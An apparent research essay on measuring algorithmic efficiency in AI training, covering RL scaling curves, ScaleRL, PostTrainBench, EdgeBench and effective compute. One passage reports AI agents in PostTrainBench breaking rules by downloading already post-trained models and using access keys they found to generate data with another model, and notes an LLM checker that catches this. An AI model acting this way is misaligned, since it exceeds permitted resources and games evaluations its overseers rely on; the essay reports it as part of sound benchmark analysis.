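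A hypothetical example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose new methods make agents 8 times as efficient on three tasks out of ten and 1.5 times as efficient on the other seven. The geometric mean, which is the right average for ratios, is about 2.5. If researchers mostly write about the three successes, the published factor will be close to 8.

The rate of progress depends on research effort as well as on the task chosen. Hernandez and Brown think rising investment was probably important in sustaining the pace they measured, and they cite figures showing that private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Performance on a task that few researchers work on may improve slowly even if the available methods suit it well, because nobody has adapted them.

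There is some reason to expect wider benefits. Hernandez and Brown attribute most of the progress since AlexNet to techniques that are not specific to photographs. One is the residual connection, which passes a layer's input forward alongside its output and makes deep networks easier to train. Residual connections later became part of IMPALA's network, which seems to have given BTR most of its advantage over Rainbow on Atari. An idea from image recognition therefore helped in reinforcement learning, but nobody could have predicted how much from the 44-fold gain on AlexNet's task.

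Selecting popular tasks can also make progress look too slow, because a fixed-target measure leaves out any efficiency gain that made the first success possible. Hernandez and Brown guess that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to match its play at Go, but nobody has tested this. Studying popular tasks could therefore overstate or understate progress overall, and more measurements on the same tasks won't show which.

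### Gains that grow with the budget

A change of method is scale-invariant if it reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, and scale-dependent if the factor varies with the budget. A small-budget benchmark measures scale-invariant gains correctly, but it can badly underestimate a method whose advantage grows with compute and overestimate one that works only in small runs.

Gundlach and colleagues found both kinds of change in language models. They reversed four improvements made since 2017 in a modern Transformer, including changes to how the network encodes word order. The older version needed more compute, but the two scaling curves had nearly the same slope, so these improvements were about equally valuable at every budget tested. Transformers and LSTMs, however, had different slopes, so the Transformer's advantage depended on the budget. They estimated it at about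 77-fold for 2017 budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues add a second scale-dependent change, in how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan scaling, an influential 2020 recipe, put most extra compute into larger models. The later Chinchilla recipe increased model size and training data in equal proportion. The two give similar results in small runs, but Kaplan scaling wastes more and more compute as budgets grow. This change and the switch to Transformers together account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, measured in doublings.

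The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the budget, even for the same methods over the same period:

| Training budget | Gain, 2012 to 2023 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | about 20-fold | 31 months |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360-fold, by extrapolation | 11 months |

The smaller budget is about a third of what DQN used on one Atari game. At that scale, language-model algorithms improved more slowly than Moore's law, which would give about a 32-fold improvement in ten years.

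This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for changing slopes by fitting hundreds of published results, and found the effect negligible. But the effect is hard to detect in such data because newer models also tended to be larger, so a gain that grows with compute looks much like one that grows with time. Controlled experiments can separate the two, which is a good reason to give Gundlach and colleagues' result more weight. However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTM's slope, since researchers have put far more effort into learning how to scale Transformers.

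*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is less cautious and describes the finding as conclusive. It offers an extreme model of what scale dependence could mean. In the usual model, capability is the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by training compute, T. In the extreme one it is

min(A, T) × T

With A at 50 and T at 100, capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but further improvements to the algorithms add nothing until compute also increases.

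The same paper gives another possible reason for the pattern. Budgets were growing, so researchers may have looked for methods that favour large budgets, which would make the bias towards scale partly a result of their choices. If compute stopped growing, they might turn to methods that save more at a fixed size.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is an example of progress at a fixed model size. Entrants train a language model with at most 124 million active parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics cards. The compute needed at this size has fallen by a factor of very roughly 1.6 a year since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. Most of the changes also worked in the contest's 350-million-parameter track, but that model is only about three times as large. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the winning changes are unlikely to scale. The size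 limit also excludes methods that help only in larger models, the kind that mattered most in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

### Does reinforcement learning have the same problem?

Gundlach and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their study, and their exponents should not be applied to it. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, whereas an agent's data change as it improves. A game score can also stop rising because the agent already plays perfectly. Their work still shows that a factor measured at one compute budget can be a poor estimate of the factor at another.

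Two examples from earlier sections suggest that the same thing happens in reinforcement learning. Wu noticed that several of KataGo's techniques, such as global pooling, made little difference early in training and more later. The distributional learning that C51 introduced was essential to Rainbow only in runs longer than about 40 million frames, so its benefit would show up in a benchmark limited to 200 million frames but not in one limited to 10 million.

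OpenAI Five used about two million times as much compute as DQN used on one Atari game. Suppose a new method is five times as efficient as an old one at DQN's budget. If their scaling curves are parallel, the factor is still five at OpenAI Five's budget. If the factor instead grows with compute as quickly as it did between LSTMs and Transformers, it would be about 300. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a typical pair of reinforcement-learning methods, because researchers rarely measure both curves.

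Some recent work makes that measurement look more practical. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied methods that, like DQN, learn to estimate future reward. They tested SAC and two others on three collections of simulated control tasks. The main quantity they varied was σ, the number of updates per interaction. They found that the experience D needed to reach a given score follows a simple curve:

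D = D_min + (β / σ)^α

More updates reduce the experience needed, but never below a minimum, D_min. The compute for a run is about 10 × N × B × σ × D, where N is the number of parameters and B is the number of experiences in each update. The 10 covers the forward and backward passes. With invented values of D_min = 100,000, β = 400,000 and α = 1, the trade-off is:

| Updates per interaction | Interactions needed | Total updates |
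|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 150,000 | 1,200,000 |

Going from one update to eight cuts the experience needed by 70% but takes 2.4 times as much compute if B stays the same. Kielak made this trade with Rainbow. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best values of B and the learning rate fall as σ rises. They could also predict good settings for high-compute runs from low-compute ones.

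Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, extended the formula to networks of different sizes by adding a term that shrinks as network size N grows. They trained networks from 256 to 4,096 units wide, with one to eight updates per interaction. Large batches (many experiences per update) helped large networks but often harmed small ones.

This is probably because these agents learn from targets that their own networks produce. A small network can't distinguish situations well, so improving its estimate for one worsens its estimate for another, which makes the next targets worse. A large batch pushes the network harder towards those bad targets. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a second network to copy the first network's targets without influencing them. Even a large second network did badly on unseen experiences when the first was small,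 but a small second network could match the targets of a large first network quite well.

A method's best settings change with the budget. For example, with eight updates per interaction, the best batch size varied about 40-fold between network sizes.

Keeping the old settings did only modest harm in these tests, though. An agent needed 1.5 times as much experience when its batch was 8 to 16 times too small, and 1.3 times as much when it was 8 to 16 times too large. Differences of this size could explain a 1.25-fold gain but not an eightfold one. The harm was also much milder than the collapse Henderson and colleagues saw when they enlarged PPO's network, so the result may not apply to other kinds of method.

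Fu and colleagues' formula predicted the experience needed with an average error of 10% on the combinations used to fit it and 18% on combinations outside that range. If the prediction were 18% too high for one method and 18% too low for another, the estimated efficiency gain would be off by a factor of about 1.4. That would be accurate enough to detect a large gain at a somewhat larger budget, but not to extrapolate by a factor of two million. All the tasks used simulated robots, and the best way to divide compute between network size and updates differed from task to task.

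### Four ways to make a benchmark more relevant

| Remedy | What it adds | What it costs | What becomes less clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several budgets | Whether the gain grows or shrinks with compute | Little for smaller runs, more for tuning | One factor becomes a curve |
| A suite of tasks | Whether the gain depends on one task | Roughly in proportion to the number of tasks | The average depends on how tasks are weighted |
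| Fixed settings | Whether the method works without expert tuning | Little, and it saves tuning on each task | A good method may look bad for want of tuning |
| Held-out tasks | Whether designers have fitted the method to the test | New tasks, and reruns of old methods on them | Outsiders can't check a test that stays secret |

Of these, adding smaller budgets takes the least compute. If the main run uses 1 unit of compute, runs at a tenth and a hundredth of that budget bring the total to only 1.11 units. The smaller runs show whether the two methods' scaling curves are parallel, diverging or about to cross. Finding suitable settings for both methods at each budget adds to the total, but the searches at the two lower budgets also take little compute.

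A suite of tasks takes much more compute to run than a single task, and its average can mislead. If a method is 8 times as efficient on half the tasks and half as efficient on the rest, the geometric mean is 2, which is not close to the result on any task. It is better to publish the factor for every task, along with the number of tasks on which either method never reached the target. Adding similar tasks also helps less than their number suggests, since fifty more Atari games would not show whether a method can control a robot.

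Choosing tasks that differ in the right ways is hard, since "legged robot" turned out to be a poor description of what makes Hopper difficult. Voelcker and colleagues suggest grouping tasks by measurable properties. One example is the effective horizon, which Laidlaw and colleagues use to estimate how hard it is to find rewards in an Atari game. If a method's gains were large only in games where rewards are easy to find, we would have a better idea of where else to expect them. Such properties can be hard to separate, since an agent may fail to find a reward because the search is long or because it can't interpret the image.

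Fixed settings suit someone who wants to train an agent on a new problem and can't afford to search for better settings. They are less suitable for a company that will train on one task many times, because it can recover the cost of tuning over those runs. A benchmark could report results for both fixed and tuned settings, and list the compute used for tuning beside the tuned result. The DQN milestone already requires the same settings for all 49 games, but entrants can choose settings that suit those games.

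Only held-out tasks deal with this last problem. The Procgen contest, for example, kept four games hidden from its entrants. Such games become less useful once organisers publish them, because designers can then adapt methods to them. Organisers can replace the games every year, but then scores from different years aren't comparable unless the older methods are also trained on the new games. An organiser with a small budget could sensibly compromise by running the old and new methods at three compute budgets on the public task, and then once each, with the same settings, on a few tasks that the designers have never seen.

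## Can reinforcement learning on language models be measured the same way?

Reinforcement learning on language models can be measured the same way as long as the old and new methods start from the same model. An Atari agent usually starts from random weights, so the count of its training compute starts at zero. A language model has already been trained to predict text, using an enormous amount of compute, before reinforcement learning begins. If the new method starts from a better model than the old one did, the resulting improvement can easily be mistaken for a better learning method.

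Some newer tests give AI agents a fixed budget to improve a model or a program. They mostly measure the agents' skill rather than the efficiency of the methods the agents use.

### How a language model learns from its own attempts

Here the agent is the language model, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Rewards usually come from tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests.

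*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) uses a typical set-up. At each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. A correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one −1. The program subtracts the problem's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct attempt counts as +1.5 and each incorrect one as −0.5. If all 16 get the same result, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem even though the attempts took compute.

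Generating the attempts uses most of the hardware. In a standard run, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 graphics cards for generation and 16 for updating the model. But by a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to learn from it, so generation accounts for only about a quarter of the FLOP. Each generating card therefore did roughly a twelfth as many operations per hour as each training card. Much of this difference is because a model generates tokens one at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each one.

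The choice of unit therefore matters even more than it did for Atari. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, so some of the gains they report may come from better use of the hardware.

### What does "the same budget" include?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which implies about 2.67 million GPU-hours of pretraining. If a new method halved the compute needed for reinforcement learning, its efficiency factor would be 2 for that stage alone but 1.02 with pretraining included, because the total would fall only from 2.77 million to 2.72 million GPU-hours.

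The problem gets worse when the starting model changes. Khatri and colleagues applied the same recipe to a model with 8 billion parameters and to Llama-4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. Scout beat the smaller model's performance with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A fixed-target measure that counted only this stage would show a sixfold gain in efficiency, although the recipe was the same. Models from different companies and years usually differ in both recipe and starting model.

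One clean design is to train the same saved copy of an openly available model with the old and new methods, using the same problems, and count only the compute used for reinforcement learning. This isolates the learning method, but the result may be specific to that model. For example, Khatri and colleagues found that computing the final layer at 32-bit precision made little difference to their finished recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model, but helped on Scout. A model that was a sensible starting point in 2025 may also be a poor test of methods designed for later models.

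The other clean design includes the starting model's training in the compute budget. This measures the efficiency of the whole process, which is what matters to someone building a system from scratch. But a large improvement in reinforcement learning barely changes the total compute, and companies often don't publish their pretraining compute.

Deciding which earlier stages to include can also be hard. Before reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues trained their model on 32 billion tokens of worked solutions. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model. Their shorter reinforcement-learning runs, of about 4,000 GPU-hours, used at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP by the same rule. Counting only reinforcement learning would therefore leave out a stage that used a similar amount of compute. If a stronger model wrote the worked solutions,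 the count should arguably include some of that model's training as well.

Fixing the starting model is the better design for measuring progress in reinforcement learning. Repeating the comparison on two or three starting models would show whether the gain depends on which model is used.

### A scaling curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used the first design for most of their experiments. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate is the share of attempts that are correct. They fitted this curve to the pass rate R after C GPU-hours:

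R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

The curve separates two kinds of improvement that a single score mixes together. A lower C_mid means that the model makes half of its gain sooner, which is an improvement in efficiency. A higher A means that the model can reach scores that the old recipe would never reach. If g is the fraction of the total gain needed to reach a target, solving for C gives

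C = C_mid × (g / (1 − g))^(1/B)

Dividing the old recipe's C by the new one's gives the efficiency factor.

The study took over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including one run of 100,000. For that run, Khatri and colleagues compared their S-shaped curve with a power law, the usual choice for pretraining. They fitted both to the run's first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500. The power law predicted a ceiling of 100% and the S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%, while the run levelled off at about 65%. Three runs of another version gave ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of one another, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

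They tested many design choices twice, first by adding them to a basic recipe and later by removing them one at a time from the finished recipe, ScaleRL:

| Design choice | Added to the basic recipe | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO update rule | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, lower efficiency |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rises from 52% to 61% | Little difference |
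| Continuous generation (PipelineRL) | Much higher efficiency | Similar ceiling, lower efficiency |
| Ignoring problems on which all attempts get the same result | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |

In DAPO, an earlier method based on PPO, clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved too far. CISPO limits the token's weight instead, so the model continues to learn from it.

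The same change could therefore raise the ceiling in one recipe and affect only efficiency in another. CISPO and 32-bit arithmetic probably overlap with other parts of ScaleRL that also stabilize training, so removing them one at a time understates their value, as it may have done in KataGo. Khatri and colleagues keep the apparently redundant components because they make training more robust. CISPO, for example, needs less careful tuning than DAPO's rule.

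*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is not entirely consistent about which changes affect efficiency and which affect the ceiling. Its abstract lists the choice of practice problems among the details that mainly affect efficiency, but in one experiment the ceiling rose when the program stopped repeating problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The main text reports similar ceilings with and without PipelineRL, but an appendix says PipelineRL changes the ceiling too.

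PipelineRL also illustrates the problem with GPU-hours. It sends each update immediately to the GPUs generating attempts, even if they are partway through one. This reduces idle time, which saves GPU-hours but no FLOP. The model also learns from more recent attempts, which could save both. Khatri and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

### When the early leader loses

Larger batches, meaning more attempts per update, slow the model's early progress but raise its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted these values for two versions of ScaleRL:

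| Attempts per update | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |

To calculate pass rates from the curve, we also need the starting pass rate. If we assume 30% for both versions, the formula gives:

| Budget (GPU-hours) | 768 attempts | 2,048 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 35% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

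The small batch is 17 points ahead at 4,000 GPU-hours and about 3 points behind at 100,000. The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. The crossing would move to about 45,000 if the starting pass rate were 20%, and to about 30,000 if it were 40%.

A fixed-target measure gives equally mixed results. If the large batch is the new method, its efficiency factor is 0.26 for a target of 50% and 0.45 for a target of 60%. The small batch never reaches 62%, so no factor can be calculated for that target. The large batch would lose a contest with a limit of 4,000 GPU-hours, even though a company with 100,000 GPU-hours should use it.

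The ceilings are uncertain enough to affect this result. If the small batch's ceiling were 2 points higher and the large batch's 2 points lower, the large batch would never catch up. Khatri and colleagues also report that the large batch did much better at every stage on separate tests, so the small batch's early lead applies only to problems like those in training.

Khatri and colleagues suggest estimating a run's ceiling from its early part, so that researchers can find recipes that work well at scale without completing every long run. This would be very useful for a fixed-compute benchmark, but the run has to be long enough to give a good estimate. Under the assumptions above, the large-batch run has made only 15% of its eventual gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, which is little evidence for estimating its ceiling.

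Their most impressive forecast was also easier than it sounds. They predicted the second half of the 100,000-hour run from the first half, but the model had already made about 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours. On the same assumptions, a forecast of no further improvement would have been wrong by less than 2 percentage points.

The study doesn't give a rate of progress. The four recipes that Khatri and colleagues compared with ScaleRL all date from 2025, which is too short a period for a reliable trend. But their method could produce a rate if researchers retrained each year's leading recipe from the same starting model and published the whole curve.

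### Giving the budget to an AI agent

In the tests described so far, people chose the training method. In several newer tests, the choice is made by an AI agent, a language model that can write code, run it and act on the results. One of the first, RE-Bench (2024), cited in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compares such agents with human experts on AI research and development tasks. Because of this comparison, the results measure the agent's skill, even when the task is to make training more efficient.

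*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. An agent gets one of four small pretrained models and has to improve the model's score on one of seven tests, with internet access and ten hours on one H100 graphics card. The agent has to find its own data and write its own training program. The tests cover maths, coding, science, health advice, creative writing and the use of software tools, and there are 28 combinations of model and test.

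In one run, Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, prepared about 203,000 training examples for a coding test. Training was only 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the examples to 20,000, fixed a missing file and trained again. It finished with a score of 37%, up from zero. Much of the skill here was in planning the work to fit the time available.

Models trained by the best agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across the tests, compared with 7.5% for the untrained starting models. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%, but agents sometimes beat those versions on a single test. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling (writing correct commands for other software), while Google's version scored 67%. The agent had only one test to prepare for, whereas Google was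 training a general assistant.

The 23.2% average also depends heavily on function calling. Rank and colleagues got an average of 18.1% just by showing the untrained models a few worked examples in the prompt. Opus 4.6 did worse than this method on four of the seven tests, but it scored 76% on function calling, where the method scored 2%.

PostTrainBench holds the starting models constant, which solves the main problem with measuring reinforcement learning on language models. But the agent still varies, and researchers usually want to compare agents. Scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5 two months later. Both agents had the same graphics card and starting models, so most of the gain probably reflects the agents' skill at using known methods.

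Some of the gap between an older and a newer agent could still come from the field's methods. Agents can search the web, so the newer agent might find a better dataset or recipe published after the older agent's test. To separate this effect from differences between the agents themselves, researchers could give every agent the same saved copy of the web. They could also give the older agent the newer agent's training recipe and see how much of the gap disappears.

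The software around the model also affects scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own agent program and 7.7% with an open-source alternative. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores by giving the agent a more structured workflow. One of them, AutoTrainess, separates the work into planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), AutoTrainess's structure incorporates human expertise in training models, so its scores partly reflect its designers' knowledge. *TrainExplorer* tests newer agents, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with the same ten-hour limit and four starting models as the original benchmark, which makes them easier to compare with earlier agents.

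The compute limit covers the graphics card but not the compute that the agent uses to think. Rank and colleagues estimate that running Opus 4.6 costs $600 to $750, not far below the $840 they give as the maximum for renting the card for all 28 combinations. Some other agents cost less than $35. An agent that thinks for longer may choose a better recipe, but the ten-hour budget doesn't include the compute it used to choose.

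Some agents also broke the rules by bringing in outside compute. They downloaded models that others had already post-trained, or used access keys they found to generate training data with another model. The organisers use a language model to check for model substitution and training on test answers, and give any offending run the untrained model's score.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a narrower test. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

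The starting program and the checks are fixed, so the rise from 3 to 52 is evidence that the agents became much better at this task. It does not show that training methods became 17 times as efficient in 11 months, so these numbers don't belong in the doubling-time formula. Each model started from the same program, and its solution did not have to be new to the field. The speed-ups are also in running time, so they can include better use of the chip as well as less arithmetic.

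Anthropic similarly warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, and that the result shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. It considers the comparisons between models and with a skilled person more informative than the size of the speed-up itself. The comparison with a person would be easier to interpret if Anthropic had also reported how long Claude took.

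Evidence about Anthropic's research as a whole shows a much smaller effect. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, concludes that the model is not close to replacing its researchers and does not meet Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reviewed internal Anthropic data and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. These figures aren't in the same units as the 52-fold speed-up, but they are a good reason not to apply it to research in general.

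Anthropic's AI research tasks for Claude Opus 4.5 also tested agents on reinforcement learning directly. They included a text-based reinforcement-learning task and another with a four-legged robot. Tasks like these could measure algorithmic progress if the organisers kept each agent's solution, counted the FLOP it needed to reach a set score, and compared that with the FLOP needed by the best published method of the time.

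### EdgeBench: a limit on interaction time

*EdgeBench* (2026), published by ByteDance's Seed research team in July, limits how long an agent can work on a task. The main limit is 12 hours of interaction. Its 134 tasks include scientific problems, software engineering, formal proofs and games, and take human experts an average of 57 hours. The agent can test its work locally, submit it to a separate program for grading, and use the feedback to improve its next submission.

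The ByteDance team calls this improvement "learning", but unlike in the reinforcement learning described above, no training run updates the underlying model. The agent improves its solution using what it has seen during the task, so the test measures its skill at using feedback.

The team ran five models three times on each task and averaged the best score so far across all the tasks. It fitted this average with a curve of the same form as Khatri and colleagues', but with hours in place of compute and a starting score of zero:

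S = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. The curve fits every model closely, with an R² of at least 0.997 (1 would be perfect). Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the average score up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point on a 100-point scale.

The formula fits closely partly because the best score so far can't fall, and because averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the long plateaus and sudden jumps in individual runs. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The results are good evidence that average progress slows in a predictable way, but they don't single out this formula.

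As with the two batch sizes, an agent that leads after 12 hours could still fall behind in a longer run if its performance levels off at a lower score.

*EdgeBench* reports that agents' learning speed doubled about every three months across models released since September 2025. This trend covers less than a year, so it has the same weakness as other short doubling times, and it wasn't measured at fixed compute. A company that runs its model on faster chips gives the agent more attempts per hour. The agents in the study also used different programs and had context windows of different sizes, and one model's service was less available in the second half of the experiment. Interaction time, like the number of frames in Atari, limits the agent's experience but not its computation. The organisers would have to count the operations each agent used, including those it used to think, to make *EdgeBench*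 a fixed-compute test.

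## What do these measurements say about the growth of AI capabilities?

AI systems become more capable partly because methods improve and partly because developers use more compute each year, so a forecast has to combine the two. Researchers measure efficiency on tasks that some system can already do, while forecasts are usually about tasks that none can do yet, and a forecast has to allow for this difference as well.

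### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a laboratory uses 10 times as much compute as it did in the reference year, and its methods are 5 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 50-fold. Matching its results with the old methods would take 50 times the original compute.

Hernandez and Brown made this calculation for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that compute for these runs grew 300,000-fold. Efficiency on AlexNet's task had improved 25-fold by 2018, and multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. The 44-fold figure doesn't apply here because the network behind it came out a year later.

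Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. It depends on an experiment that nobody has done, in which researchers scale up the methods of 2012 until they match the systems of 2018, adding compute, parameters, data and some tuning but no new ideas. The estimate also applies a factor of 25, measured on photographs at AlexNet's small compute budget, to different and much larger training runs, such as those for AlphaZero and OpenAI Five. Hernandez and Brown think 25 is more likely to be too low than too high, partly because training efficiency in translation improved 61-fold in only three years.

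The choice of algorithmic efficiency factor changes the total only slightly. A 300,000-fold increase in physical compute is 18.2 doublings, and a 25-fold efficiency gain adds 4.6, for a total of 22.8. The total would be 21.2 doublings with a factor of 8, as in Go, and 24.1 with a factor of 61. Most of the growth came from physical compute, and most of that came from spending more and running more chips at once. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, accounts for only about an eightfold increase over the period.

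Multiplying growth in compute by growth in efficiency also assumes that the two are independent, which may be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If some methods save more compute at larger budgets, measured efficiency rises partly because budgets do. Slower growth in budgets would then slow efficiency growth too, and a forecast that kept efficiency growing at its old rate would be too high.

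*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the results of 179 language models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. In its analysis of efficiency, capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore adds the same number of points, and a 7.5-million-fold increase doesn't make a system millions of times more capable. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Exponential growth in effective compute is thus compatible with linear growth in capability on this scale.

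### The first time a capability appears

Hernandez and Brown argue that the algorithmic gain that produces a first success is probably larger than the later reductions in the compute needed to repeat it. A fixed-target measure misses that first gain. AlexNet reached a new level of accuracy, and they believe that scaling up earlier systems to match it would have taken far more compute. They suggest that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold gain or more.

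Their example from reinforcement learning is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading professionals at Go. They guess that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute to match it. Unlike DQN, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, and it learned from human games before it played against itself. Some of the difference would therefore come from human data rather than better methods.

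The later savings in Go were eightfold for AlphaZero and about fiftyfold for KataGo. Together they make a saving of about 400-fold, which is a generous estimate because KataGo was compared with a replica of AlphaZero that may have wasted compute. If the guess about DQN is right, the step to AlphaGo was a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, which is more than both later gains combined.

Jones found that in Hex, ten times as much training made up for about a 15-fold reduction in search. At that rate, making up for the loss of the 800-position search that AlphaZero used in Go would take about 300 times as much training compute. This rough check makes a factor of 1,000 look plausible. The support is weak, though, because the Hex networks had learned from search during training, whereas DQN would train without it, and because Hex on a small board is much simpler than Go.

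A better test would be to train DQN and a search-based agent on small Go boards at several compute budgets, then repeat the comparison on larger boards. If DQN still needed about 1,000 times as much compute as the search-based agent to reach the same strength as the boards grew, the guess would look right. If that factor shrank, the guess would be too high. DQN might also level off below the search-based agent's strength, which would leave the factor undefined.

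They also argue more generally that, far enough back, the only method available is to try every possibility. A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. Any program that plays well is an astronomical improvement on checking them all.

The comparison between DQN and AlphaGo shows that the total gain before a first success can be enormous, but it gives little information about how fast that gain happened. Go programs were already using tree search before DQN existed, so the difference between the two systems didn't arise in the few years that separate them and can't be put into the doubling-time formula. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that the measured savings leave out a lot of past progress, but it is much harder to justify adding a particular number of doublings per year to make up for it.

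Dorner accepts that solving a new problem may represent more progress than solving an old one with less experience. But he points out that reinforcement learning could already be valuable if it became cheap and reliable enough for tasks that agents can do in simulation, such as controlling traffic lights. For those uses, reducing the experience agents need matters more than solving another problem for the first time.

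### Who gets the capability, and when?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more groups can reach a given level of performance, because reaching it takes less money. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys higher performance. The paper adapted both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to savings in data.

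In their model, performance p depends on the investment i, in dollars:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of operations that the money buys, and f_a gives the performance that those operations produce. Better hardware improves f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. With hardware held constant, a fixed-target measure captures the algorithmic part of the access effect, and a fixed-budget measure captures the algorithmic part of the performance effect.

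In an invented example, three developers have $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to spend on training, and a certain capability would cost $1 billion to reach with today's chips and methods. If costs fall tenfold every two years, the richest developer reaches it in two years, the next in four and the poorest in six. By then, the richest can train a system that would cost $100 billion today. All three then have the original capability, but the richest developer is still ahead and has probably found others.

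Pilz and colleagues note that a ceiling on performance changes this result. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little left to gain and others can catch up. The same is true of a board game that several programs play perfectly. Leaders can also extend their advantage by increasing their budgets faster than others or keeping new methods secret, or give it up by publishing a trained model's parameters, which lets others use the model without training it.

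The distinction limits what we can learn about the frontier from a fixed-compute benchmark. When an agent matches DQN with a hundredth of the compute, we learn that many more people could train an agent as good as DQN. To learn what the largest developers will be able to do, we would need to know how the new method performs at their budgets. Even that might not be enough, because Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as the reward an agent earns, from capabilities, the real problems it can solve, and a capability may appear suddenly while performance improves smoothly.

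### Why estimates for language models range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Researchers have studied efficiency gains far more in language models than in game-playing agents, but their estimates for language models still differ widely. The last column of this table gives the estimated time a developer with one-hundredth of the leader's original budget would need to reproduce the leader's result. These estimates rest on the assumption that AI chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite.

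| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Halving time for compute | Years to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3-fold | 8 months | 3.2 |
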